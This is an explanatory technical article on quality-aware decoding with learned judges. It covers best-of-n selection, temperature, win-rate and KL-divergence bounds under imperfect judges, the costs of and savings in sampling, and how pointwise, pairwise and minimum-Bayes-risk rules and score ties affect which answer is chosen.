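# Quality-aware decoding with learned judges: best-of-n selection and what its win rates measure

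## What quality-aware decoding is

Quality-aware decoding is a way to improve a language model's output without retraining it. The model generates several answers to the same prompt, a separate evaluator scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. The evaluator is usually another learned model, called a judge. Because the judge's scores alone determine which answer is returned, researchers also use the procedure to test judges by swapping one for another and checking which one selects better answers.

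### How a model writes an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the four possible continuations of "So long and thanks for" are "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. Decoding means using a rule to pick one of these tokens. The token is added to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text.

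Greedy decoding picks the most probable token every time, here "all", so the same model and prompt give the same answer on every run. Jurafsky and Martin find the resulting text generic and often repetitive. Greedy decoding remains popular in evaluations, where reproducibility matters more than variety. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of generation methods, describe it as widely used and point to Google's report on its Gemini models. Jurafsky and Martin's claim that nobody uses it with large language models in practice therefore seems too strong.

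Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so "all" comes up 44% of the time and "that" 8%. Each choice changes the probabilities for the next one, and two runs that differ in a single early token can end as quite different answers. A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how much chance there is. The model divides every logit by τ before applying softmax:

$$p(w) = \frac{\exp(u_w/\tau)}{\sum_{v}\exp(u_v/\tau)}$$

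where $u_w$ is the logit of token $w$. At τ = 1 nothing changes. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. At 10 all four words sit near a quarter. At 0.3, a setting that recurs in experiments with judges, the same arithmetic gives "all" about 0.72 and "the" about 0.26.

Quality-aware decoding needs some of this randomness. Ten greedy runs produce ten copies of one answer, and a judge can do nothing with those.

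### Two kinds of judge

Unit tests can check a program, and *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes systems that sample many solutions and use such tests to choose one. Requests such as a condolence letter or a travel plan have no equivalent test, so a learned judge has to choose among the samples.

The simpler kind of judge is a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the reward. Developers typically train it on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt with a label, usually from a person, marking the better one. Training pushes the better answer's reward above the worse one's. The scale is arbitrary, so a reward of 1.7 means little unless you compare it with the reward for another answer to the same prompt.

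The other kind of judge is a language model that writes its verdict as text, typically some feedback followed by a score. In direct assessment, it scores a single answer, for example from 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers and picks the better one. Some of these judges are general-purpose models prompted to evaluate answers, while others are trained specifically for judging.

*M-Prometheus* (Pombal, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical example from the training data of its multilingual judges. The instruction, in French, asks for the programme of a three-day town festival that would draw in the whole community on a budget of 50,000 euros. The judge's input contains this instruction, an answer to it, and a rubric describing what each score from 1 to 5 means for inclusiveness. The accompanying feedback lists free shuttles, multilingual signs and reduced prices as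 strengths and vagueness about disabled and neurodivergent visitors as a weakness, and the score is 4. A reward model would have produced only a number, without reasons, though a number is enough for choosing an answer.

### One prompt, four candidates

For example, a user might ask, "My pancake recipe calls for buttermilk and I have none. What can I use?" The generator, the language model that produces the answers to select from, samples four answers, called candidates. The judge then scores each candidate by direct assessment.

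| Candidate | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Thin plain yoghurt with a little milk and use the same amount | 4 |
| B | Use ordinary milk, it makes no difference | 2 |
| C | Put a tablespoon of lemon juice in a cup, fill it up with milk, wait five minutes; the acid also helps the pancakes rise | 5 |
| D | Four paragraphs on the history of buttermilk, then a mention of sour cream without quantities | 3 |

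The user gets C and never sees the other three. This simplest form of quality-aware decoding is best-of-n sampling: draw n candidates, keep the one with the highest score. With $s(x, y_i)$ for the judge's score of candidate $y_i$ on prompt $x$, the returned answer is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{i = 1, \dots, n} s(x, y_i)$$

and n is 4 here.

With n = 4, the method takes four generations and four calls to the judge, and both counts grow in proportion to n. It leaves the generator's weights unchanged. As Welleck and colleagues point out, it doesn't need access to them either, so it also works on a model available only through a paid interface.

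A different judge could have chosen a different answer. For example, a judge biased toward long answers might have given D a 5 and C a 4, and the user would have received D. No judge could have improved on the best of the four answers, so if the generator had written four versions of B, the money spent on selection would have been wasted.

### Selecting judge, evaluating judge, reference and baseline

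The judge in the table is the selecting judge. Citing its score of 5 as proof that candidate C is a good answer would be circular, because C was chosen on the basis of that score. An experimenter who wants to know whether selection helped needs a separate evaluation, either from people or, far more often because it is cheap, from a second model. This second model, the evaluating judge, is used only after C has been chosen.

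In the experiments that matter here, the evaluating judge compares C with a reference answer, a fixed answer to the same prompt that usually comes from a stronger model. The judge also compares the reference with the generator's baseline output, which is what the generator would have produced without selection, normally its greedy answer. The baseline and the reference are easy to confuse because selected answers are in some sense compared with both. The judge compares selected answers directly with the reference, and the aim of selection is for them to do better in that comparison than the baseline does.

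*Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that used different models to generate, select and evaluate answers. Five Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each sampled 30 candidates per prompt, and Prometheus-2-7B, a small specialist judge, selected the best one. GPT-4o then compared both the selected answers and the generators' greedy answers with GPT-4's answers on the 805 prompts of the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. After a correction for length, the greedy answers won about 26.7% of these comparisons on average over the five generators, and the best-of-30 answers won 28.4%. Both sets lost to GPT-4 most of the time, but the relevant measure of selection is its gain over the greedy baseline, which was a modest 1.7 points.

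Some experimenters convert the results into Elo ratings. Each system gets one rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one system beats the other. The experimenters then use the ratings of the selected answers and the baseline to calculate an implied win rate between the two, although the evaluating judge never compared them directly. An implied win rate of 50% means that selection changed nothing on average.

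The term "reference answer" can be confusing because it has two meanings. In an evaluation, it is the answer that the selected output is compared against, and the judge that selects the output doesn't need to see it. In the M-Prometheus prompt format, it is an optional model answer that the judge can use as a standard when scoring.

An experimenter can use the same model to select answers and to evaluate them. The selected answers would then do well almost by construction, whether or not a human reader would like them. Using two different models reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because both models can give high scores to the same bad answers.

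### Where the idea came from

Quality-aware decoding got its name in machine translation. For years the standard aim there was to find the most probable translation. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

and finding the maximum over all possible texts is usually too expensive, so systems approximated it. Greedy decoding is a crude approximation. Suppose the first token can be P with probability 0.6 or Q with 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.3 after P and 0.9 after Q. Greedy decoding takes P and ends at 0.18, missing the text that starts with Q at 0.36. Beam search, the usual method in translation, keeps several partial texts in play at once and so misses less.

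Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a search that always finds the model's most probable translation and ran it on 2,169 sentences with an English-to-German model. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. The exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a human translation that runs from 0 to 100, while beam search scored 30.3 and greedy decoding 29.3. The ordinary methods had therefore produced decent translations largely because they failed to find the most probable ones. An empty translation can be the most probable partly because every extra token multiplies the total probability by a number below one, and a good long translation has to share its probability with all its paraphrases.

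Researchers disagreed about the cause. Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the models for not properly accounting for whether a translation conveys the content of the source. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blamed the search for the most probable translation. They sampled 1,000 translations per sentence from the models and found that on average these covered only between 16.4% and 57.8% of the total probability, depending on the language pair, even on text similar to the training data. When probability is spread this thinly, which translation ranks first is close to an accident. The sampled translations matched human ones reasonably well in length and word choice, which suggests that the models had learned something useful. The models could therefore produce good translations, but the top of the probability ranking was the wrong place to look for them. The two papers agree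 on this last point, which is all that quality-aware decoding requires.

Eikema and Aziz did not expect a single randomly sampled translation to beat beam search. Any gain has to come from choosing well among many samples, which requires a score other than the model's own probability.

Reordering a list of candidates began in parsing and speech recognition, and *Quality-Aware Translation Models* (Tomani, Vilar and colleagues, 2023) traces its use in translation back to 2004. Earlier work mostly ranked translations by word overlap, a poor guide to the quality of individual sentences. By 2022, better metrics used neural networks trained to predict human ratings, and some needed no human translation for comparison.

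Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022) used these metrics to choose the translation, and named the approach in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*. Their framework generates candidates and then ranks them, and any generation method can be combined with any ranking method. It treats two lines of work as variants of one procedure: reranking, which scores each candidate on its own, and minimum Bayes risk decoding, which scores each candidate by its average similarity to the others. They also asked people to rate the results, and found that a better metric score did not always mean a better translation.

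Meanwhile, researchers aligning language models with human preferences had also begun using best-of-n sampling, with reward models to pick the best answer. Welleck and colleagues cite AlpacaFarm, a 2023 project in which picking the best of 1,024 answers was competitive with training the model by reinforcement learning on human preferences. In their 2024 experiment, Wu and colleagues combined the two lines of work by applying the translation researchers' framework to general instructions, such as requests for writing, code and advice, and using language-model judges as the rankers.

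### Two uses, and a by-product

Most people who run quality-aware decoding care whether the returned text is better than the baseline output by enough to justify n generations and n judge calls. They care little whether the improvement comes from the judge or from a generator that happened to produce a wide range of candidates.

The same procedure can be used to test a judge. The experimenter holds the generator, the number of candidates, the reference answers and the evaluating judge fixed, and changes only the selecting judge. If the answers chosen by one judge then do better than those chosen by another, the difference should come from the selecting judges. Pombal and colleagues proposed this as a complement to the usual benchmarks, which measure how often a judge agrees with known verdicts but not whether it can improve another model's output. A gain shows that the selecting judge's scores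 lead to answers that the evaluating judge rates more highly, but it takes further argument to conclude that the selecting judge is good.

Selected answers can also serve as training data. Wu and colleagues ranked models' candidate answers using minimum Bayes risk decoding with Prometheus, then trained each model on pairs of its own best and worst candidates. The trained models' greedy answers were generally about as good as the original models' selected ones, so sampling and judging can be done once, during training, instead of for every prompt.

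## Sampling n candidates and how much the best of them can gain

The possible gain from best-of-n sampling depends on how much the n candidates differ in quality, and a good judge achieves more of it than a poor one. The simplest case to start with is a judge that never makes a mistake, since no real judge can do better with the same candidates.

### The ceiling with a perfect judge

Suppose the generator writes 30 answers to a prompt and a perfect judge picks the best one. The generator then writes one more answer to the same prompt, with the same settings. All 31 answers are independent draws from the same distribution, so each has a 1 in 31 chance of being the best of the whole set. If the newcomer is the best, it beats the judge's pick. In the other 30 cases out of 31, the best answer is among the original candidates, and the judge finds it. The pick therefore beats a fresh sample 96.8%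 of the time. For n candidates, the same argument gives

$$P(\text{pick beats fresh sample}) = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

which is 80% for n = 4 and 99% for n = 100.

The formula n/(n+1) for the win rate of the best of n candidates against a fresh sample assumes that ties never happen. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that n/(n+1) is an upper bound for any generator, and that repeated answers pull the win rate below it. Its simplest example is a generator with two possible answers, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. With many candidates the pick is almost always the good answer, but so are half of the fresh samples, and a tie counts as half a win, so the win rate can't rise above 75%. A prompt asking for the capital of France also produces many ties, because most samples are the same few words. Long answers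 rarely repeat. If no single text has a probability above δ, and no two different texts are exactly equally good, the win rate falls short of n/(n+1) by at most (n−1)δ/2, which is about 1.5 percentage points for n = 30 and δ = 0.001.

The 96.8% win rate doesn't measure how much better the selected answer is. The best of thirty almost identical pancake answers would beat a fresh sample just as often, even if the difference were too small for a cook to notice. The baseline is also weak, since it is another random answer from the same generator rather than the greedy answer or a reference answer from a stronger model.

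### How far selection moves the output

Best-of-n changes how likely the user is to see each answer. The standard measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Each answer has a ratio, its probability under best-of-n divided by its probability under ordinary sampling, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the answers that best-of-n returns. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 0 nats means that selection did not change any answer's probability.

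The calculation is short if u stands for an answer's percentile, the share of the generator's answers that the judge would score lower. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, use the same rescaling and point out that u is also the answer's win rate against a fresh sample, at least by the judge's scores. Ordinary samples spread evenly between u = 0 and u = 1. All n draws fall below a given u with probability $u^n$, so the highest of them has density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is then

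$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(n u^{n-1}\right)\right] = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

because log u averages −1/n for the highest of n draws.

At n = 30 this comes to 2.43 nats. Since $e^{2.43}$ is about 11, a typical selected answer is roughly 11 times as likely under best-of-30 as under ordinary sampling. No answer becomes more than 30 times as likely, because it has only 30 chances to appear, so a text the generator would write once in a million tries remains very rare. Training has no such built-in limit, which is one reason researchers regard best-of-n as a gentle way to change a model's behaviour.

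Beirami and colleagues proved that log n − (n−1)/n, which many papers used as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound, and a loose one when answers repeat. In the two-answer example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n gets.

The formula does not depend on whether the judge is right, so a judge that always preferred the longer answer would shift the output distribution just as far as a perfect one. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that best-of-n gets essentially the highest win rate possible for a given divergence, but the wins are measured by the same ranking used to select the candidates.

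Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, allow the judge to be wrong and measure its error by how often it ranks two ordinary samples differently from their true quality. Selection can make an answer up to n times as likely, so it can make these errors up to n times as common, and quality can decline at large n. But they prove that with a well-chosen n, best-of-n is within a logarithmic factor of the best worst-case guarantee on win rate that any method could give with the same samples and scores.

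### A judge that is only partly right

We can model an imperfect judge by assuming that the quality of a prompt's candidates is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the judge's scores are also normal. The within-prompt correlation ρ is the correlation between score and quality among candidates for the same prompt. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured ρ = 0.27 for GPT-5 on Chatbot Arena prompts. In the normal model, a judge with that correlation picks the better of two random candidates about 59% of the time.

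Write S for the judge's score, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A candidate's quality is then

$$Q = \mu + \sigma\left(\rho S + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z\right)$$

where Z is everything about the candidate's quality that the score misses. Selection takes the candidate with the highest S. Call the expected maximum of n standard normal variables $m_n$. The selected candidate's S averages $m_n$, while its Z averages 0, as it would for any candidate, because the judge's choice had nothing to do with Z. The expected gain over a random candidate is therefore

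$$\text{gain} = \rho\,\sigma\,m_n$$

David and Galambos worked out the general case. Their lemma, which *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) restates, also gives the variance of the selected candidate's quality. It is $\sigma^2(1-\rho^2(1-v_n))$, where $v_n$ is the variance of the maximum of n standard normals. A fresh sample has mean μ and variance σ². Subtracting one from the other and treating the difference as normal gives the win rate:

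$$P(\text{pick beats fresh sample}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho\, m_n}{\sqrt{2-\rho^2(1-v_n)}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At n = 30, $m_n$ is 2.04 and $v_n$ is about 0.25. With ρ = 0.27, the fraction is 0.55/1.39, or 0.40, and the win rate is about 65%. At ρ = 1, the approximation gives 96.6%, close to the exact 96.8%.

| n | Divergence bound (nats) | Expected maximum $m_n$ | Win rate, ρ = 1 | Win rate, ρ = 0.5 | Win rate, ρ = 0.27 |
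|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 80% | 65% | 58% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 91% | 71% | 62% |
| 30 | 2.43 | 2.04 | 97% | 78% | 65% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 99% | 83% | 69% |

Returns diminish quickly as n grows. Four candidates give half the gain of thirty, and going from 30 to 100 raises the gain by less than a quarter. For large n, the expected maximum grows roughly like $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, so a tenfold increase in n adds little.

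It's also very hard to make up for a weak judge by sampling more candidates. Matching the expected quality of a perfect judge's pick from four candidates takes about 31 candidates with a judge of ρ = 0.5, and more than 8,000 with ρ = 0.27. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) describes ρ as an exchange rate between computing and capability, since at any n the gain is exactly ρ times the gain with a perfect judge.

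These results need more assumptions than the n/(n+1) result does. Quality must be a single number, and whoever compares the answers afterwards must use that same number. The candidates must be independent draws. Scores must have no ties, though a judge that scores in whole numbers from 1 to 5 will produce many. The table also uses one value of ρ for every prompt, although some prompts are surely easier to judge than others. The strongest assumption is that the judge is as reliable among the highest-scoring candidates as among average ones.

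There is some evidence against normality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) plotted quality scores for 8,192 answers to each of four prompts. The scores departed from a normal distribution mainly in the tails, where best-of-n selects when n is large. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* tested the exchange rate in a synthetic setting where the judge had exploitable flaws as well as random noise. A judge with a measured correlation of about 0.50 obtained only about 0.32 of the perfect judge's gain at n = 4,096. The paper warns that errors can go in either direction when the normal model doesn't hold. I would therefore use the table as a rough guide for a few dozen candidates, but wouldn't rely on the formula for thousands.

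### What temperature does to the candidates

In the normal model, temperature matters through the average quality of the candidates, μ, and their spread, σ.

If the temperature is too low, the candidates are near-copies and σ is close to zero, so the gain ρσ$m_n$ is also close to zero. Differences in wording alone don't help, since a judge that ranks thirty paraphrases of one answer is ranking noise. Landesberg also notes that best-of-n is less useful when the candidates are nearly identical.

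A wider spread helps in two ways, because it also makes the judge's task easier. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus random error with standard deviation $\sigma_J$. The correlation ρ is then $\sigma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\sigma_J^2}$, and

$$\rho\,\sigma = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\sigma_J^2}}$$

*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) derives this factor for a verifier that chooses among proposed actions, and notes that the gain grows almost in proportion to σ once σ is much larger than the judge's error. With a weak judge, the gain grows faster than that; if ρ starts at 0.27, doubling σ raises ρ to 0.49 and makes the gain about 3.6 times as large.

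A high temperature also lowers μ, because the generator picks unlikely tokens more often. Over several hundred tokens, this leads to more errors, digressions and broken sentences. The best of 30 such answers may be far better than their average but still worse than the greedy decoding output.

This problem appeared in translation experiments. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* compared candidates from plain sampling, at the model's own probabilities, with candidates from nucleus sampling. Nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold p, here 0.6. In the "So long and thanks for" example, this would leave only "all" and "the". With up to 200 candidates per sentence, selecting from plain samples mostly did much worse than beam search without selection. Selecting from nucleus samples clearly beat beam search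 on COMET, a learned metric of translation quality. The plain samples were more varied, but too many were bad.

The best temperature is the one that maximises μ + ρσ$m_n$, so it depends on the judge and on n. It is higher for a good judge with many candidates than for a weak judge with four. An experiment that compares judges at a single temperature may therefore favour some of them.

### Splitting the gain over greedy decoding

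Most experiments compare the selected answer with the greedy answer, which the win rates above leave out. The gain over greedy is the sum of two differences:

$$Q_{\text{selected}} - Q_{\text{greedy}} = \left(Q_{\text{random}} - Q_{\text{greedy}}\right) + \left(Q_{\text{selected}} - Q_{\text{random}}\right)$$

where $Q_{\text{random}}$ is the average quality of a candidate picked at random. The difference between the random candidate and the greedy answer is the effect of sampling, and the judge has no part in it. The difference between the selected and the random candidate is the effect of selection, ρσ$m_n$ in the normal model.

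For example, take a quality scale from 0 to 100 with σ = 10, a judge with ρ = 0.27, and a greedy answer that is 4 points better than the average candidate. With n = 4, selection gains 2.8 points, which leaves the selected answer 1.2 points worse than the greedy one. An experimenter who saw only that result might conclude that the judge was useless. With n = 30, selection gains 5.5 points, and the selected answer is 1.5 points better than the greedy one. It beats the greedy answer about 56% of the time and a fresh sample about 65% of the time.

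Comparison with greedy decoding can also overstate the gain from selection. Greedy text is often repetitive, and if the evaluating judge scores repetitive text lower, a random candidate might beat the greedy answer by 2 points. Best-of-n would then show a 2-point gain even if the selecting judge chose at random.

A random-selection control separates the effect of selection from the effect of sampling. The experimenter picks one of the same n candidates at random and evaluates it in the same way as the selected answer, or averages the scores of all n. This requires no new generations, only more calls to the evaluating judge. JETTS, a benchmark for judges, includes such a baseline. Without one, a figure like the 1.7 points that Wu and colleagues found for best-of-30 over greedy decoding is hard to interpret, because it could be a larger gain from selection minus a loss from sampling. The control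 matters less when comparing two judges on the same candidates, since the effect of sampling is the same for both.

*Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports one set of results in which accuracy fell from 0.451 with a single answer to 0.335 with best-of-3, and attributes the drop to the selector. In the normal model, selection can only do worse than a random candidate if ρ is negative, which would mean that the selector tended to score wrong answers higher than correct ones.

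### What the candidates cost, and how to save on them

Best-of-n selection requires n generations and n judge calls. The judge calls can take more compute than the generations if the judge is a large language model that writes feedback before each score. Minimum Bayes risk decoding takes even more compute because the number of comparisons between candidates grows with n².

Sampling 30 candidates doesn't necessarily make the user wait 30 times as long, since the generator can write them in parallel, but memory limits how many it can write at once. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) puts practical values of n between 4 and 128. It notes that matching the best training methods may take 1,000 to 60,000 candidates, which would need dozens or hundreds of processors.

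Their method, speculative rejection, saves computing by abandoning weak candidates before they are complete. It relies on a correlation between a reward model's score for the beginning of an answer and its score for the whole. They illustrate this with a prompt asking how to break into someone's bank account. A refusal scored 2.92 on its opening and 8.19 when complete, while a compliant answer scored −1.88 and −0.50. The algorithm starts with far more candidates than the processor could finish. Whenever memory is about to run out, the reward model scores the partial answers, and the algorithm drops a fixed fraction of them, those with the lowest scores, and continues the rest.

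In one example with 1,000 candidates, dropping the low-scoring ones after 256 tokens would have saved about 85% of the tokens without losing the best answer, if the cut-off score had been chosen perfectly. Nobody knows the right cut-off in advance, so real savings depend on the prompt. On prompts from AlpacaFarm, ordinary best-of-n needed 16 to 32 processors to reach the reward that speculative rejection reached on one, in similar time. This comparison uses the reward model's own scores, so it measures how efficiently the method finds high-scoring answers, which are better answers only to the extent that the reward model judges quality well. The method is also less suited to answers whose flaws appear late, such as a proof that goes wrong in its last line.

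Another way to save is to vary n by prompt. If the best candidate so far is at percentile u, Jacobson and colleagues show that N more candidates raise the expected percentile by

$$\frac{N}{N+1} - u + \frac{u^{N+1}}{N+1}$$

Ten more candidates raise the percentile of the best one by about 31 points on average if the best so far is at the 60th percentile, but by only about 1 point if it is at the 95th. One adaptive method draws a batch, estimates the best candidate's percentile from the scores, and then decides whether to draw a second batch and how large to make it. In simulations on 24 combinations of generator, reward model and prompt set, it matched the reward of best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer generations. It would have saved 25.0% if it had known each prompt's true score distribution. Drawing one candidate at a time could save nearly half, but the user would have to wait for each in turn.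 When the simulation penalized waiting time and assumed that a batch took equally long whatever its size, the savings almost disappeared.

The simplest adaptive rule is to return the first answer whose score exceeds a threshold. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested this rule on Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles. With about two draws per prompt, the rule was more accurate than an adaptive majority vote at any budget. A threshold that one answer in 30 passes needs 30 draws on average, the same number as best-of-30. By Beirami and colleagues' formulas, the threshold rule beats a fresh sample 98.3% of the time on the judge's own scores, compared with 96.8% for best-of-30, but its divergence is higher, at 3.40 nats compared with 2.43.

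When all the candidates are bad, best-of-n returns the least bad one. A fixed score threshold can reliably reject such answers only if a given score means the same thing for every prompt, which a reward model's arbitrary scale doesn't guarantee. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) let annotators reject all the answers on offer when labelling the training data, so that a score of zero marks the border of acceptability for each prompt. Their system samples in small batches and stops once a candidate clears the threshold. In an experiment on film-review sentiment, it let through 70% fewer unacceptable answers when tuned for reliability and ran over 22% faster when tuned for speed.

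Distillation trains the generator to imitate its own selected answers, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment, so it no longer has to sample and judge n candidates for each prompt. Gui and colleagues' BonBon method trains a model to reproduce the best-of-n distribution, and the trained model had high win rates with little change in other aspects of its answers. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, presents another method with the same aim. However, distillation also trains the judge's mistakes into the model's weights, and correcting them takes another round of training, whereas best-of-n only needs a different judge.

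## How a judge's scores become a choice

The best-of-n formula assumes the judge's score is a precise number, but a language-model judge usually outputs only a whole number from 1 to 5 or the letter of the better answer. A selection rule has to turn these outputs into one choice. Different rules can select different answers even with the same judge and candidates, and they vary widely in how much computation they need.

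### Direct assessment

The pancake example used direct assessment, and the top score won. This rule takes n judge calls, which can run in parallel.

The judge scores each candidate separately, so it has to apply the same standard in every call. The typical failure is a tie, where a lenient judge gives many candidates the same top score and the rule can only choose among them at random.

### Round-robin comparison

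In a round robin, the judge compares every candidate with every other. For n candidates, this takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four candidates, 45 for ten and 435 for thirty. Each win earns a point, and the candidate with the most points goes to the user.

Many judges favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) therefore runs each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time. A candidate that wins both times gets one point, and if the verdict changes with the order, each candidate gets half. This doubles the number of calls to n(n−1), or 870 for thirty candidates. A judge that always picked the first answer would give every candidate the same total, so its bias would favour no candidate, but the final choice would be random.

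Verdicts can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. All three then have equal points, even though the judge picked a winner in every comparison.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Language-model judges agree with people more closely when they can compare an answer with a good reference answer, but a user with a new question doesn't have one. Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses the other candidates as stand-ins. Write $u(y_i, y_j; x)$ for the judge's score of candidate $y_i$ when $y_j$ fills the reference slot of its prompt. The rule returns

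$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{i = 1, \dots, n} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u(y_i, y_j; x)$$

The average estimates how well a candidate would score against a random answer from the same generator. The judge has to score each pair in both directions, because scoring A against B is not the same as scoring B against A. The formula as written also scores each candidate against itself, so thirty candidates take 900 judge calls, or 870 without the self-comparisons.

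Majority voting is a special case, as *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) points out. If u is 1 when two candidates reach the same final answer and 0 otherwise, each candidate's average u is its share of the vote.

The rule fails when most candidates make the same mistake. Suppose that, of four answers generated for the pancake cook, three were that ordinary milk makes no difference and one was to add lemon juice. The lemon juice answer would be compared with three wrong references, while each wrong answer would be compared with two that agree with it and only one that doesn't. A judge with knowledge of baking could still favor the lemon juice answer, but the prompt may discourage this. Wu and colleagues' prompt for general-purpose judges describes the reference as the best possible answer from a human expert, when it is only another sample.

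### How ties limit selection

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, measured how often direct assessment ends in a tie. They took 5,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer according to GPT-4, and had 12 judges score each answer separately. On a scale from 1 to 5, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored the better answer higher for 50.1% of the prompts and gave both answers the same score for 42.5%. Prometheus-2-7B scored the better answer higher for 20.6% and tied on 60.3%. Most answers look good without another for comparison, and the judges scored generously. On a 10-point scale, some of the strongest judges gave the worse answers an average score between 7 and 8.

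Leniency alone would do no harm, because best-of-n, as Landesberg notes, needs only the right order among the candidates for one prompt. The harm comes when the top candidates get the same score, which loses their order. Suppose a judge ranks answers perfectly but gives a 5 to the best 40% of what the generator writes. Of 30 candidates, about 12 get a 5, and the experimenter picks one of them at random. In the normal model, an answer from the top 40% is on average 0.97σ better than a random candidate, while the best of 30 is 2.04σ better. Rounding therefore removes more than half the gain, and the judge does slightly worse than one with exact scores and only four candidates. Sampling more wouldn't help, because the experimenter would still be picking at random among the 5s.

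### Getting finer scores from the same judge

A judge computes a probability for every possible score before it writes one, and the written score normally shows only the most likely. An average over all of them keeps the rest of the information:

$$\bar{s}(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} k \, p(k \mid x, y)$$

Here $p(k \mid x, y)$ is the probability of score k, and K is the highest possible score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, illustrate this with two short stories. The most likely score for both is 5, but their average scores are 3.84 and 3.31, so using the average breaks the tie. The method needs no extra judge calls, but it needs token probabilities, which some paid interfaces don't show.

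Wang and colleagues found that the average score was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt and test set. On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, averaging raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3% when it scored answers without writing out its reasoning. Its most likely scores had tied on 35% of the pairs. The averages picked the better answer in 69% of those ties, because they reflect differences in the judge's probabilities that the most likely score leaves out.

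Writing out reasoning before scoring can cancel the benefit of averaging over a judge's score probabilities. Once the judge has written reasoning that supports a 4, it puts nearly all its probability on 4, so the average barely differs from the written score. On RewardBench, averaging raised Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy from 64.3% to 64.6% with reasoning and from 66.0% to 75.2% without it.

Averaging can also fail. In an experiment by Girrbach and colleagues, judges scored answers from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts. Averaging raised the rank correlation between a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge and a ranking by GPT-5-Mini from 0.30 to 0.45, but lowered it from 0.40 to −0.15 for Qwen3 14B. Prometheus produced no usable averages in this experiment because it didn't output only a number as instructed. It worked well for Wang and colleagues, so the prompt format is a more likely cause than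 the model. An experimenter should check each combination of judge and prompt before relying on the averages.

An experimenter without access to the probabilities can instead sample several scores per candidate and average them. When Girrbach and colleagues had judges score the same answer ten times at temperature 0.7, the steadiest judges gave their most frequent score 70 to 80% of the time, and Prometheus-2-7B only 40 to 50%. But it takes many calls to detect small differences this way. Suppose a judge gives candidate A a 5 with probability 0.4 and otherwise a 4, and gives candidate B a 5 with probability 0.3 and otherwise a 4. The token averages are 4.4 and 4.3, so one call per candidate is enough to rank A first. Averages of ten sampled scores rank A first only about 68% of the time, counting a tie as half. Repeated scoring does have an advantage with judges that write feedback, since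 each call can follow a different line of reasoning.

Using a finer scale to reduce ties has had mixed results. When Girrbach and colleagues moved from 5 points to 10, the Llama judge's ties fell from 42.5% to 27.1%, and it ranked the newly separated pairs correctly more than twice as often as incorrectly. Prometheus-2-7B's ties fell by half, but it ranked the newly separated pairs correctly only about half the time, so the finer scale had mostly replaced ties with noise. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o did slightly worse on a 99-point scale than on a 9-point one. Its most likely scores tied on 20% of pairs instead of 17%, and its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%.

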